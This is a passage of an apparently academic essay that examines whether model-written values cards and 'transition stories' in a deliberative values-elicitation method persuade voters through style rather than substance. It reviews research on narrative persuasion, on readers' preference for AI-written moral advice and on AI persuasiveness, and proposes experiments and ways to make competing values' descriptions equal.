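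Those experiments measured absorption without controlling it, so some students may have been less absorbed because they had noticed false notes. A fourth experiment, with 258 students and a different story, addressed this problem by having some of them look for words too difficult for a ten-year-old. This reduced their absorption, and their beliefs agreed less with the story. *Empowering Stories* reports two more experiments, on readers' sense of control over their own lives. The second provided evidence that stories persuade through both absorption and identification with the main character, but the first showed no such role for identification.

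A transition story is probably less absorbing than a nine-page account of a murder. Green and Brock also point out that stories usually imply beliefs without stating them, which gives readers little reason to be critical. But the astronomy story states its moral at the end, and voters read it in order to judge it. Attachment to the narrator may matter more than absorption in the plot. The narrator is likeable, speaks in the first person and says they have grown, and many people would feel unkind disagreeing.

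### How large the effect is

Braddock and Dillard (2016), in *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives*, pooled studies of whether people adopt the views in a story. They found correlations of 0.17 for beliefs and 0.19 for attitudes, or roughly 0.35 and 0.39 standard deviations. These figures probably overstate what a story adds to a plain argument, because some studies compared a story with no message or an unrelated one.

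Stories have more modest effects when compared with other messages on the same subject. Oschatz and Marker (2020), in *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research*, pooled 14 studies and found that stories changed attitudes and intentions, but not beliefs, more than non-narrative messages did. *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication* reports an overall correlation of only 0.063 across 25 studies. It found no significant effect for printed stories, which is somewhat reassuring because transition stories are also text.

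Stories are not clearly more persuasive than statistics. *The persuasive effects of narratives* (Ma and Nan, 2025) reviewed 30 earlier reviews and found mixed evidence on that comparison, though stories did better than other alternatives. On environmental topics, *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion* (Choi, Chen and Guo, 2025) found that stories increased people's sense of risk and intention to act, while the effect of statistics on attitudes depended more on circumstances. But there are hardly any statistics on whether curiosity is wiser than discipline, so a voter has little to weigh against the story.

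A wisdom judgment is an evaluation, so it is more like an attitude than a factual belief. In the earlier calculation with fifteen voters and two equally good values, an effect of 0.39 standard deviations would give the favored value a majority about 89% of the time, and the much smaller effect from health research would do so about 65% of the time. The stories also consistently favor whichever value the model chose as the endpoint. Voters in the case study rarely disputed that choice, either because it was a good one or because the stories persuaded them.

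### Personal experience in moral disagreements

Personal experiences seem to have a particular advantage over facts when people disagree about morality. Across a series of studies in Kubin, Puryear and colleagues' *Personal experiences bridge moral and political divides better than facts* (2021), participants judged opponents who based their views on either personal experience or facts. In an experiment with 177 people, opponents who cited experience seemed more rational than those who cited facts (by 0.51 standard deviations) and earned more respect (by 0.38). People don't expect this advantage. When the researchers asked another group what would make them respect an opponent's moral opinion, 56% mentioned facts and 21% mentioned personal experience.

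Experience worked best when it was relevant to the issue, involved harm, and happened to the speaker rather than to a friend or stranger. The advantage disappeared when people already agreed, or when they disagreed about something trivial such as blenders. In a study of immigration policy, participants considered a layperson's experience truer than a scientist's research.

Kubin and colleagues deliberately chose not to study persuasion, since people can respect an opponent without agreeing. This would normally limit what their results imply about votes, but voters on a transition story answer a question about the narrator. Someone who merely finds the narrator sensible may say yes, and the system counts that answer in favor of the value. The narrator of the astronomy story has relevant first-hand experience and has suffered a little from discipline. The effect would probably be stronger in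 the abortion scenario, where people disagree more strongly and the harms are more serious.

### Stories from language models

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people made decisions with the help of an AI system's predictions, and some also received a narrative explanation written by a language model. The explanations made people rely on the predictions somewhat more, but did not make their decisions substantially more accurate, however persuasive they were. This was measurable because the task had correct answers. If transition stories had the same effect, nobody would notice, because judgments about wisdom can't be checked against known correct answers.

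*Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) describes debates between people and a chatbot. Participants who changed their opinion rated personal stories most persuasive (50%), but opinions shifted most often (83% of the time) when the chatbot encouraged people to consider real organizations or sources. People's reports of what persuaded them may therefore be unreliable.

### The case for stories as deliberation

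Klingefjord and colleagues compare their method to deliberative democracy, in which citizens learn from one another before they decide. In their view, voters can make an informed judgment because a transition story gives them the moral reasoning behind a change. They found that people could apply the special definition of "wiser" when they had a specific story to judge. Afterwards, 70.3% of participants agreed that they had learned something about other people's values, and 75.2% agreed that they had gained respect for the other participants.

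Charles Taylor's philosophy supports a stronger version of this defence. Taylor describes moral learning as a series of "epistemic gains", in which each new view corrects an error or omission in the old one. A person doesn't have to derive the new view from an ultimate principle. If he is right, an account of how someone changed their view is itself the argument for the new view, and a voter who never hears about the narrator's exhaustion can't tell what discipline left out.

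However, a transition is evidence only if somebody has made it. GPT-4 invented the narrator and the friend who liked astronomy, so the story shows only that such a change is imaginable. Voters can still compare the story with their own lives. A parent who has tried both rewards for effort and trips to the planetarium may recognise something true in it and so have a good reason to vote yes, but the evidence would come from the parent's memory, not the story.

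The survey figures only weakly support the defence. The cards come from other participants, so people may have learned from them what others value, but knowing that someone values curiosity is different from knowing that curiosity is wiser than discipline. Kubin and colleagues' findings suggest that personal stories can increase respect whether or not they contain good reasons. In a real deliberation, someone who believed in discipline could have answered the narrator.

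Another result supports the defence more strongly. When the graph was finished, Klingefjord and colleagues showed participants their own value between one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise. They mention no story at this step, and 89% of participants thought their value's position was fair. This suggests that much of the agreement doesn't depend on a story. But participants already knew how others had voted, and people can accept a result as fair without agreeing with it. In an appendix, the team describes the same 89% as endorsing the wiser value over their own, which is a stronger claim.

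### Telling learning from persuasion

A voter who has learned why curiosity is wiser than discipline should reject an equally good story about the opposite change. Here is an invented one with the same number of sentences as the original and almost the same length:

> I used to believe that curiosity was the key to success. I followed my passions, looked for whatever excited me, and waited for inspiration. But I often felt scattered and disappointed. One evening a friend showed me the notebook in which she had drawn the moon every night for a year. I started my own, and went out to draw even on cold nights when I would rather have stayed indoors. I no longer needed to wait for inspiration, because my nightly routine kept me going. I realized that discipline can lead to deeper and more lasting personal growth and achievement.

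Suppose researchers randomly gave each voter one of the two stories, and 80% of those who read about the move towards curiosity said yes to it. If only 20% of those who read about the move towards discipline said yes, voters would clearly be responding to the values. If 70% did, the two figures would add up to 150%, so at least half of all voters would have approved of whichever story they read.

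Approving of both changes can be reasonable, because a dutiful person can learn from curiosity and someone who never finishes anything can learn from discipline. In that case, neither value makes the other unnecessary, so the graph should have no arrow between them.

Researchers could also give voters the reasons without a plot, telling them only that discipline can exhaust people and that curiosity can keep them working for hours. If just as many voters preferred curiosity, the plot would not explain their votes. If fewer did, the plot might have been persuading people, but a follower of Taylor would reply that removing the plot had removed part of the argument.

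A useful test would therefore keep the plot but give the narrator a bad reason for changing. The narrator's eyes could still light up over astronomy, but the narrator would come to value curiosity because it impressed the friend. Voters who follow the reasoning should approve of this change much less often. Those absorbed in the story may hardly notice the bad reason, like the students who circled few false notes.

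Researchers could also ask people who voted for curiosity whether it would help a child who has to memorise French verbs. Someone who understands why curiosity helps should also see where it might not. *The effects of narrative versus non-narrative information in school health education* likewise treats learning and persuasion as separate outcomes, in lessons about alcohol. Its researchers expected plain information to teach pupils more and stories to persuade them more.

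Repeating the vote a few weeks later would be less useful, because an opinion can evidently last even if the person never learned a good reason for it. Oschatz and Marker found that stories still affected attitudes more than other messages did when researchers measured again later.

### Real stories from participants

Klingefjord and colleagues suggest that real transition stories from participants' conversations might replace the generated ones, and expect this would make the process more legitimate and robust. The interview they print in full already contains such a story. The participant, who opposes abortion, recalls suspecting a pregnancy in college and says it would have ended in abortion. The participant says they have since "matured" in faith and no longer support abortion rights.

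GPT-4 can't invent this evidence, because it comes from someone who has held both views. But another participant may have moved from strict religious obedience to "Informed Autonomy" and regard that as maturing too. A tool would therefore need to collect changes in both directions and show voters how common each one is. If 40 people had moved from one value to another and 5 had moved the other way, those numbers would be more informative than the best of the 45 stories. Even these numbers would call for some caution, since people like to think of their changes of mind as growth.

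Real stories would probably sway voters as much as invented ones. Green and Brock labelled the mall story as journalism, fiction or a doctor's dream, and the label made little difference to readers' beliefs, though many readers misremembered the label. Real stories would also differ more in quality, because some people tell their own story better than others. A vivid account of leaving discipline behind could win votes that a duller account from someone with better reasons would not.

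## Does a language model's wording raise a value's standing?

A language model wrote every card and every story in the 2024 case study, so any preference people have for the way models write can't favor one card over another unless the model writes better about some values than others. Such a preference could still distort votes in a tool that let some participants write their own cards. It could also make people too willing to accept a card as a description of what they care about.

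### Students against GPT-4

A computer passes a Turing test if judges can't tell its answers from a person's. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) adapted the idea to moral explanations in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*. They showed 286 American adults ten pairs of short answers about why an act was or wasn't wrong. The acts ranged from armed robbery to wearing a T-shirt at a funeral. GPT-4 had written one answer in each pair, and a student on an introductory philosophy course had written the other.

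At first the participants didn't know a computer was involved, and only seven guessed. They compared each pair on ten qualities, choosing one answer or stating no preference. The table shows GPT-4's average lead on six of these qualities, meaning the number of pairs it won minus the number it lost. The last column converts the lead into wins and losses, assuming no ties.

| Quality | GPT-4's average lead | Equivalent result over ten pairs |
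|---|---|---|
| More intelligent | 2.96 | 6.5 to 3.5 |
| More rational | 2.40 | 6.2 to 3.8 |
| Agree with it more | 2.10 | 6.05 to 3.95 |
| More trustworthy | 1.54 | 5.8 to 4.2 |
| More virtuous | 1.17 | 5.6 to 4.4 |
| More compassionate | −0.01 | 5 to 5 |

Aharoni and colleagues call the overall effect large, but their measure reflects how consistently participants favored GPT-4 more than how strongly they favored it. For wisdom judgments, the differences between traits matter more. Model-written text would have a clear advantage with voters who take "wiser" to mean more intelligent, a smaller one if they take it to mean more virtuous, and none if they take it to mean more compassionate.

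Raters picked the best answers from 68 students, but the comparison still didn't control for several differences. GPT-4's first answers were so much longer that the researchers capped them at 600 characters, and the final ones still averaged 405, compared with 324 for the students'. The researchers corrected the grammar in both sets and removed phrases such as "In my opinion", but they didn't match tone or structure.

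In its answer about the robbery, GPT-4 gives its verdict in a four-word sentence, then mentions the victim's right to safety and personal autonomy, and ends by referring to a "cycle of addiction and harm". The student says the robber hurt an innocent man whether or not he pulled the trigger, and calls the victim hard-working, a detail that isn't in the scenario. GPT-4's answer is more formal, but it also gives a reason that would apply to any robbery, so a reader who preferred it could have been responding to the formality or the reason.

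A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), attributes the preference to style. Aharoni and colleagues had already conceded that style and content are hard to separate, since readers use word choice to work out what a writer means. An experiment could try to separate them by rewriting the student's reasons in GPT-4's style and GPT-4's reasons in the student's style, then testing whether people prefer GPT-4's style or its reasons.

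### A newspaper ethicist

Students writing a few sentences for a course are a fairly weak comparison for a language model. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o with a much stronger writer, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' dilemmas in the New York Times column "The Ethicist". According to Scientific American, 900 people recruited online rated GPT-4o's advice "more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct" than Appiah's. The Decoder reports that the advice covered 50 dilemmas and that the raters found no significant difference in nuance. In an earlier study by the same team, a GPT model's moral explanations also scored higher than those of ordinary people, though the differences were small.

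Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) point out in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* that GPT-4o may have been trained on some of these columns. They used 20 dilemmas published after the release of GPT-4, the model they tested. They also gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies and had it write in a similar style, to make differences in language less likely to determine the result.

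Raters in their pilot included business students, members of the public, and academics and clergy with expertise in ethics. When people rated one piece of advice at a time on a seven-point scale, the model's advice averaged only 0.11 points higher, a difference well within chance. When they saw both pieces and had to choose the more useful one, they chose the model's 57% of the time. The figure was 59.6% for members of the public, 55.5% for the ethics experts and 51.3% for the business students, though only the public's preference was statistically significant on its own.

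In the main study, 212 people compared the same pairs of advice without knowing who wrote them, and picked the model's 53.7% of the time. In the earlier calculation with fifteen voters and two equally good values, an advantage of this size would give the model's card a majority about 61% of the time. The competing advice came from a professional philosopher, so a card by an ordinary participant would probably do worse against the model's.

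GPT-4's lead over Appiah looks smaller than its lead over students. Matching the style could explain this, but so could the fact that Appiah reasons better than most undergraduates. Meincke and colleagues acknowledge that their participants judged the advice's substance and delivery together.

Four dilemmas went against the general pattern. On these, people who read both pieces of advice chose the model less often than people who were only asked whether they would rather consult a human expert or an AI. These dilemmas, such as whether to move beach gear that somebody had left unattended, were less emotional than the others. Appiah had told the reader clearly what to do, while GPT-4's advice was more abstract. So readers can prefer a person's advice to a fluent model's when the person gives more usable guidance.

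### Telling people that a model wrote it

Another 211 people in the main study saw the same pairs with the authors named. They chose the model's advice 46.8% of the time, about 7 percentage points less often than those who didn't know the source. People were assigned to see the names at random, so the names must have caused the difference. The effect was modest compared with people's initial reluctance. Only 27.4% of those who had to choose an adviser without reading any advice chose the AI.

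In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) found a similar prejudice using older models from the GPT-3.5 family. Their 230 participants read justifications for choices in 60 scenarios, guessed whether a person or a model had written each one, and said whether they agreed. Participants agreed more with the models about "personal" dilemmas, such as whether to push somebody off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley, and more with humans about choices with no moral stakes. But in all kinds of scenario, they agreed less with a text if they believed a model had written it, whether or not one had.

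Believing that a machine wrote an argument may not have caused participants to disagree with it. Each participant both rated the argument and guessed its source, so some may have disliked it first and then guessed that it came from a machine. The experiment by Meincke and colleagues avoids this problem because the researchers decided who would see the authors' names.

Garcia and colleagues also tried to make one model's answers seem more human by having GPT-3.5 shorten them and add typing errors. Participants then no longer favored the model in personal dilemmas, although its original answers had no statistically significant advantage there either. The researchers infer that the quality of the language probably affects how acceptable a moral judgment seems. However, neither length nor typing errors predicted whether people agreed with a text, and shortening the answers may also have removed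 some of the reasoning.

Specific words did predict agreement. People tended to reject justifications containing "lives", "save" or "deaths", which often weighed harms against benefits, and to accept ones containing "murder", which often condemned killing outright. Participants were probably responding to the arguments themselves, since these words are closely tied to the argument being made.

A chatbot had just interviewed the participants in the case study, so many must have assumed that it wrote the cards too. Any resulting distrust would affect both cards in a pair equally. But if a tool labelled one card as written by an AI and the other as written by a fellow citizen, the first card might lose several points because of the label alone.

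### Group statements, poems and complaints

Like a canonical card, a statement drafted by a language model can represent several people at once. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler and colleagues (2024) had a language model mediate for small groups in Britain. Members wrote down their opinions on a political question, and the model drafted a statement the whole group might endorse. Members preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators about 56% of the time. Outside judges also rated the model's statements as clearer, more informative and fairer.

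Clarity is largely a matter of presentation, but how informative and fair a statement is depends on what it includes, so the model didn't win on style alone. The researchers had also trained the model to write statements that group members would endorse, so its success shows what training for approval can achieve. A general chatbot might do less well. If a company trained a model on people's approval of values cards, the cards might become more agreeable without becoming more accurate.

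Poetry shows the effect of style more clearly, since readers judge a poem mostly by its wording. In *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*, Porter and Machery (2024) compared poems by famous poets with imitations by ChatGPT. Non-expert readers rated the imitations higher on qualities such as rhythm and beauty, but gave lower ratings when told that an AI had written a poem. Porter and Machery suggest that the imitations were simpler and that readers mistook the difficulty of the real poems for incoherence. This fits the experiments in which needlessly long words made readers think less of a writer. Readers of values cards may likewise prefer a model's plain statement to a person's more original one, even if they could learn more from the person's.

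Complaints to financial firms have more consequences for the reader than poems or survey answers do, because the firm may have to pay. Shin and colleagues studied complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US agency that forwards them to the firms. Complaints that appeared to be written with a language model were more likely to end in relief for the consumer, such as a refund.

The correlation doesn't prove that polished wording won the refunds. Researchers have to guess from the text whether someone used a model, and they sometimes guess wrong. People who used one may also have been more persistent, kept better records or had stronger cases. The public data make such differences hard to allow for. For example, *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025), which analyses 687,241 complaints from the same database, has to estimate education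 from the share of graduates in the consumer's area.

A model can also improve a complaint's content, for example by putting the events in order or asking for a specific remedy. The firm's staff would have good reason to respond to these improvements. Similarly, if the model's interview helps a participant notice what they care about, their values card may become more persuasive because it describes a better value.

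### Style or information?

Newer models are very persuasive in conversation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested several, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, against human persuaders. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in a typed conversation with a person or an AI, without being told which, and rated it again. The table shows how far each kind of persuader moved opinions, compared with a chat about a non-political topic.

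| Persuader | Average shift in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human length and speed | About 9.7 |
| AI without limits | 13.9 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and they had chosen the issues themselves. Before coaching, they took a minute and a half to write a message of about 54 words, while the AI systems wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI systems to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the systems did no better than the coached debaters.

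The AI lost its advantage when its messages had to be short, which suggests that an appealing style was not the main source of that advantage. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the advantage mostly to the amount of information the AI gave. It made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation without length limits and about 12 with them. Across thirteen groups of conversations, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. The number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of words did.

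The researchers also looked for signs of a confident style. The AI systems used fewer emphatic words than people did, but also fewer hedges, and adjusting for these differences didn't reduce their advantage. Human persuaders who relied mainly on stories, shared values or sympathetic questions did no better than those who relied on facts. This suggests that a personal story may not always have an advantage, although the persuaders chose their own methods.

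Information here includes false claims. The number of accurate claims predicted 75% of the variation in persuasion, less than the total number of claims did. Participants seemed largely unable to tell when their partner was making things up. Hackenburg and colleagues can't say why the number of claims matters. Each claim may persuade a little, a longer list may be more likely to include an argument that suits a particular reader, or people may take a large number of claims as a sign of a strong case.

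The number of claims can't be the whole explanation, though. The published figures imply that the coached debaters made only four or five claims per conversation, yet they tied with an AI that made about twelve. Their claims may have been better chosen, or something else about their writing may have compensated for the smaller number.

A values card holds a few dozen words and usually contains no checkable facts, so a model writing one can't use its greatest strength. The best comparison is therefore the limited AI, which only equalled the best debaters. But most people who might write their own card are not champion debaters, and the limited AI moved opinions about twice as far as random members of the public did, though the two were tested in different studies. A model-written card could have a considerable advantage over one written by an ordinary participant.

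Five to ten months later, the AI's persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people who answered again. This decline does little to protect an elicitation tool's results, because people vote within minutes of reading a card.

### Recognising oneself too easily

A model's wording might also affect whether people think a card represents them. The Barnum effect is the tendency to accept a flattering general description as specifically about oneself. In the classic example, from 1949, students accepted a sketch that Forer had taken from an astrology book as a description of themselves.

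Klingefjord and colleagues report that 89.1% of participants felt well represented by the process, but some of the conditions for a Barnum effect were present. A values card describes something the participant is supposed to cherish, so it is nearly always flattering. It also comes straight after a private conversation, so people have good reason to think the system wrote it for them, even when the system retrieved a card written for somebody else.

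But Forer's sketch used nothing his students had told him, whereas participants in the case study had spent several minutes explaining what mattered to them and could object to the card. The method is also meant to produce specific criteria, which are harder to mistake for one's own than a remark that would suit nearly anyone. In the abortion scenario, for example, a card about helping a girl see her life through the eyes of someone older will not appeal to everybody.

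The case study contains one rough indication that participants didn't approve of everything. In the extra step with six cards, they selected only about 38% as wise to apply in their scenario. If they had been accepting any well-written card, the figure should have been much higher. However, choosing from a set encourages people to be selective, and a person can think a value wise without feeling that it describes them.

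The 89.1% also refers to the whole process. Someone might feel represented because the conversation was patient and attentive, whatever the chatbot wrote at the end. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, people felt 6.8 points less understood on a 100-point scale when the AI had to write short, slow messages. Feeling understood therefore seems to depend partly on how much a model writes and how quickly, as well as on how closely its replies follow what people say.

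To find out how much of the approval reflects an accurate card, researchers could secretly give some participants a card written for someone else. The card should come from the same scenario and be equally well written, but describe a value that the system classified as different. Suppose 89% of participants said their own card represented them, and 60% said the same of a stranger's card. Up to 60 of every 89 approvals could have come from people who would have approved either card. If only 10% accepted a stranger's card, the Barnum effect would explain very little of the approval.

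People have more than one value, so they can be right to accept a stranger's card. A parent who talked about curiosity may also care about discipline. Researchers could also show participants four cards, including their own, and ask which one best describes what they said. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. If 85% chose correctly, the cards would capture real differences between people, even if many participants would have approved some of the others. The correct card should avoid distinctive phrases from the interview, or people could recognise it from those alone.

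Klingefjord and colleagues say that participants left the interview with a better idea of what was important to them, but even this test would not show why. The interview may have helped them discover a value they already had, or it may have offered them an attractive description that they then adopted. They would recognise the card as theirs either way. To help distinguish the two, researchers could ask participants to describe their value in a sentence before the interview, then have other people match those sentences to the finished cards.

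### One writer for every value

Having one model write all the cards removes an obvious source of unfairness. Suppose a retired teacher and a warehouse worker who learned English late in life both answer the homework scenario. The teacher wants ChatGPT to encourage curiosity, and the worker wants it to help the boy take pride in finishing things. If they wrote their own cards, the teacher's would probably read better, and voters might favor curiosity because of that. When the model writes both, the cards have the same format and equally good grammar.

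The comparisons with human text suggest that an elicitation tool using participants' own words would give educated and fluent people an advantage unrelated to the wisdom of their values. Even the best answers from 68 students seemed less intelligent than GPT-4's, and the weakest would presumably have seemed less intelligent still.

However, the model can equalise only the writing. When a participant answers in three or four words instead of giving plenty of detail, the model fills the gaps with whatever usually goes with such answers in its training text. The "Religious Adherence" card shows that it can add feelings nobody mentioned. A less fluent person may receive a card that reads as well as the teacher's but is less faithful to what they meant. If they approve it because it sounds flattering, the error will go unnoticed.

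The model may also write better about some values than others. Doctors, lawyers and philosophers have written about informed consent for decades, so a model's training data contains many good ways to describe "Informed Autonomy". It probably contains much less writing by members of a small religious community about what obedience means to them. Even the title "Religious Adherence" sounds more like a census category than something a believer would say. Aharoni and colleagues raise a related concern, that a model's training data may over-represent dominant Western political ideologies.

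None of the experiments comparing models with people tested whether a model's advantage depends on how common a value is, so the size of this effect is unknown. A model might even describe rare values well, because it has fewer clichés to repeat about an unfamiliar idea. But if a model does describe common values better, those values would benefit in every run. By contrast, when participants write their own cards, a value's wording depends partly on who happens to describe it, so different values could benefit in a second run with new people.

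For example, if better wording gave each common value 55% support against an equally good rare one, the common value would win about 65% of majority votes among fifteen people. The distortion in any one vote is small, but over ten such pairs the common values would win six or seven on average. Using several models would help only if they had learned from different texts.

For most pairs of values, using one model to write the cards is probably fairer than using hundreds of people, because people clearly differ in how well they write, while it is so far only plausible that the model words some values better than others. The model may not be fairer when a common value competes with a rare one. To test this, researchers could ask articulate people who hold each value to write a card for it, then ask others who hold the same value to choose between that card and the model's. If holders of rare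 values rejected the model's card much more often than holders of common ones did, the model would be describing rare values less well.

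## How can the descriptions of competing values be made equal?

Even when one model writes every card, the cards for competing values can differ in imagery, tone and length, as the discipline and curiosity cards did. Designers can reduce these differences by limiting the format, controlling what voters see, or rewriting cards to match, though each method can also change the value it is meant to present fairly.

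### Limits on the format

Descriptions that follow the same template can still differ in length. Klingefjord and colleagues use the same template for "Igniting Curiosity" and "Honest Exchange", but the first has a list of 24 words and the second a list of 54. A designer could remove most of these differences by allowing at most four items of ten words each, but someone who cares about six things might then lose two of them. Setting a minimum would do more harm, because a person with only two criteria would get a padded card. An editor can often even out the number of items by merging two that overlap or splitting a long one, without changing what the card tells people to attend to.

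Having one model write all the cards equalises writing skill, but it alters some people's words, and how they come across, much more than other people's. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, asked 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs about political proposals. A model then wrote its own version of each paragraph, and other people rated both versions without knowing that AI was involved. Writers whose own paragraphs made them seem unconfident (the 10th percentile) gained 18.3 points out of 100 in perceived confidence, while those who already seemed confident (the 90th percentile) gained 2.6.

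Designers can match reading levels with a formula based on word and sentence length. This should reduce the disadvantage of a card that is hard to follow, but such formulas are unreliable for short texts. For example, replacing a three-syllable word with a one-syllable word in a ten-word item lowers the Flesch-Kincaid grade by more than two school years. A simpler word may also be less exact. Asking a few people with weaker English which words they stumble over is safer.

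Emotional tone is harder to match, because feelings are sometimes part of a value. The card "Embodied Authenticity" is about noticing "sensations of openness or constriction" when speaking. If an editor removed the sensations to make the card calmer, little of the value would remain. But "genuine" in "genuine curiosity" is mostly praise. Editors could reasonably keep feelings that a person should notice and cut words that only make the reader feel something.

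### Labels, exposure and warnings

During a vote, the tool could replace titles with neutral labels such as "K" and "M" (A and B might suggest a ranking). This would prevent a striking title from winning votes, and the matching step already ignores titles. But voters would find the cards harder to remember and discuss, so the tool should show the titles again afterwards. Labels achieve little if the transition story keeps repeating the word "curiosity".

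Equal exposure means that voters see competing cards equally often and in balanced positions. The case study did not always do this. In the extra step where participants chose from six cards, the system started with the 12 cards that had won the most votes per showing and the 12 newest, so a card that did well early could get more exposure. A fairer schedule would show each card to a voter at most once and place it on the left in half of its showings.

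The system normally gives people stories close to their own value. A strictly equal schedule would instead ask some of them about values they have hardly thought about. It also couldn't make a rival value as familiar as the one they had just discussed, so designers might exclude people from votes on their own card.

Warning voters about style is easy, and a similar caution reduced the advantage of rhyming sayings. But warnings don't always work. In a follow-up study with 669 writers, Röttger and colleagues gave some of them warnings, such as that AI tends to make opinions seem more extreme. The warnings had no reliable effect on how often writers edited the AI's text or preferred it to their own. Voters may find the advice easier to take because they are comparing other people's values, whereas the writers were choosing how to present themselves.

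### Matching values on attractiveness

Personality tests have a similar problem, because people tend to choose answers that make them look good. In the 1950s the psychologist Allen Edwards built a test around a remedy called desirability matching. Raters judge how attractive each statement is, and the test pairs only statements with about equal ratings. Someone choosing between "I help others" and "I finish what I start" can't just pick the nicer-sounding answer, so the choice should reveal more about them.

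Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) used a modern version of this procedure in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*. They started with 98 statements about five personality traits. Two language models rated how desirable each statement would be in an adult, from 1 to 9, and the researchers checked these ratings against human norms. An optimisation program then selected 30 pairs, each with statements about two different traits, to minimise the largest desirability gap within any pair, which was 0.18 points.

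Researchers gave a forced-choice personality test made of matched pairs to nine language models playing invented characters, and told them to answer either honestly or to make the best impression. The instruction to impress distorted scores much less on this test than on ordinary rating scales, and the test still largely recovered the characters' personalities. No people took the test, though the researchers cite studies in which forced choices also reduced faking by people.

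How well the descriptions are matched depends on how many people rate them and what context the raters are given. *Modeling Faking in the Multidimensional Forced-Choice Format* describes a test whose statements were matched using ratings from 33 psychology students, and leaves open whether the matched statements are equal. *Study Protocol on Intentional Distortion in Personality Assessment* plans to use about 250 raters per country and show them a job description, since a trait may be more desirable in one job than another. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of one point, the average rating has a standard error of about 0.17 points with 33 raters and 0.06 with 250.

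The method has a more basic flaw when applied to values cards. People are judging which value is better, and a value may be attractive because it is better, so matching the cards on attractiveness could remove a real difference between them. Attractiveness can be treated as a distraction in a personality test because respondents only report which statement is true of them.

Suppose a card's attractiveness is the sum of its value's merit (m) and the appeal of its wording (w). If card A scores 6 for merit and 1 for wording, and card B scores 7 and 0, both total 7, so the tool would pair them as equals even though B has the better value. In general, if m<sub>A</sub> + w<sub>A</sub> = m<sub>B</sub> + w<sub>B</sub>, then m<sub>B</sub> − m<sub>A</sub> = w<sub>A</sub> − w<sub>B</sub>. Whenever two matched values differ in merit, the wording of the worse one must be more appealing by the same amount.

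Matching would also exclude most pairs in which one value is clearly wiser. This would leave the tool with close pairs, where wording is most likely to decide the vote.

Attractiveness ratings are more useful for comparing several wordings of one value, because the value's merit is the same in each. A model could write five versions of a card, and the tool could use the one with the middle rating. This would remove unusually good or bad phrasing, though a value that the model describes well every time would keep its advantage.

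Some psychologists doubt that forced choices solve the problem even in personality tests. In *Why Forced-Choice and Likert Items Provide the Same Information on Personality*, Bäckström and Björklund (2023) conclude from simulations that when a test has many items, forced choices capture the same information as rating scales, including people's tendency to give desirable answers. They recommend wording the items neutrally instead. On a values card, an editor could delete praise such as "genuine" or "authentic" without making the value itself less admirable.

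### Rewriting once and rewriting twice

A language model can rewrite hundreds of cards cheaply, but it usually changes more than it was asked to. In *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite 300 personal stories. On average, all three used longer words, a more varied vocabulary, more commas and fewer first-person pronouns, even when told only to "rewrite" the story. Asking them to preserve the author's voice reduced the average size of the changes by 32%.

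Suppose a researcher wants to know whether ornate wording wins votes, and asks a model to rewrite a plain card in ornate language. The new card may also have better grammar or an extra idea, so if it wins, any of these changes could be the reason.

In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) developed a remedy for the same problem with reward models. They rewrite each text twice, first to change a feature and then to change it back, and compare the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original.

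They tested this on film reviews, using a feature that shouldn't matter, namely whether a review starts with a vowel. They added typing errors to the reviews that did, then asked GPT-4o to change how each review started and nothing else. GPT-4o corrected the errors as well. One review received these scores:

| Version | Starts with a vowel | Typing errors | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Many | −7.6 |
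| Rewritten once | No | None | −5.6 |
| Rewritten twice | Yes | None | −5.6 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. Comparing the two rewrites correctly gives zero, because neither has any errors. To estimate a feature's effect, the researchers average the difference between the two rewrites over many texts. Their estimate stayed near zero however many errors they added, while the estimate from single rewrites became less and less accurate. When they applied the method to the length of answers, the results suggested that longer answers raise reward models' scores much less than simple comparisons imply.

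Reber and colleagues prove that the method works assuming that the model makes the same kinds of unintended change in both directions and that these changes add the same amount to the score whether or not the text has the feature.

Both assumptions are doubtful for values cards. A model will tend to add ideas when it makes a card ornate and remove them when it makes a card plain. Good grammar may also matter more on an ornate card, where a mistake looks pretentious. The researchers tested the method on programs that score text, so it may work less well with human voters.

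Designers could still adapt the idea to prepare cards for a vote. If one card is plain and its rival is ornate, a model could rewrite the ornate card in plain prose, and make the plain card ornate and then plain again. Both cards would then be plain and show the model's writing habits. But the model might add an idea while making the plain card ornate, and if that idea remained in the final version, the card would no longer describe what its author meant.

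### Checking that the meaning is the same

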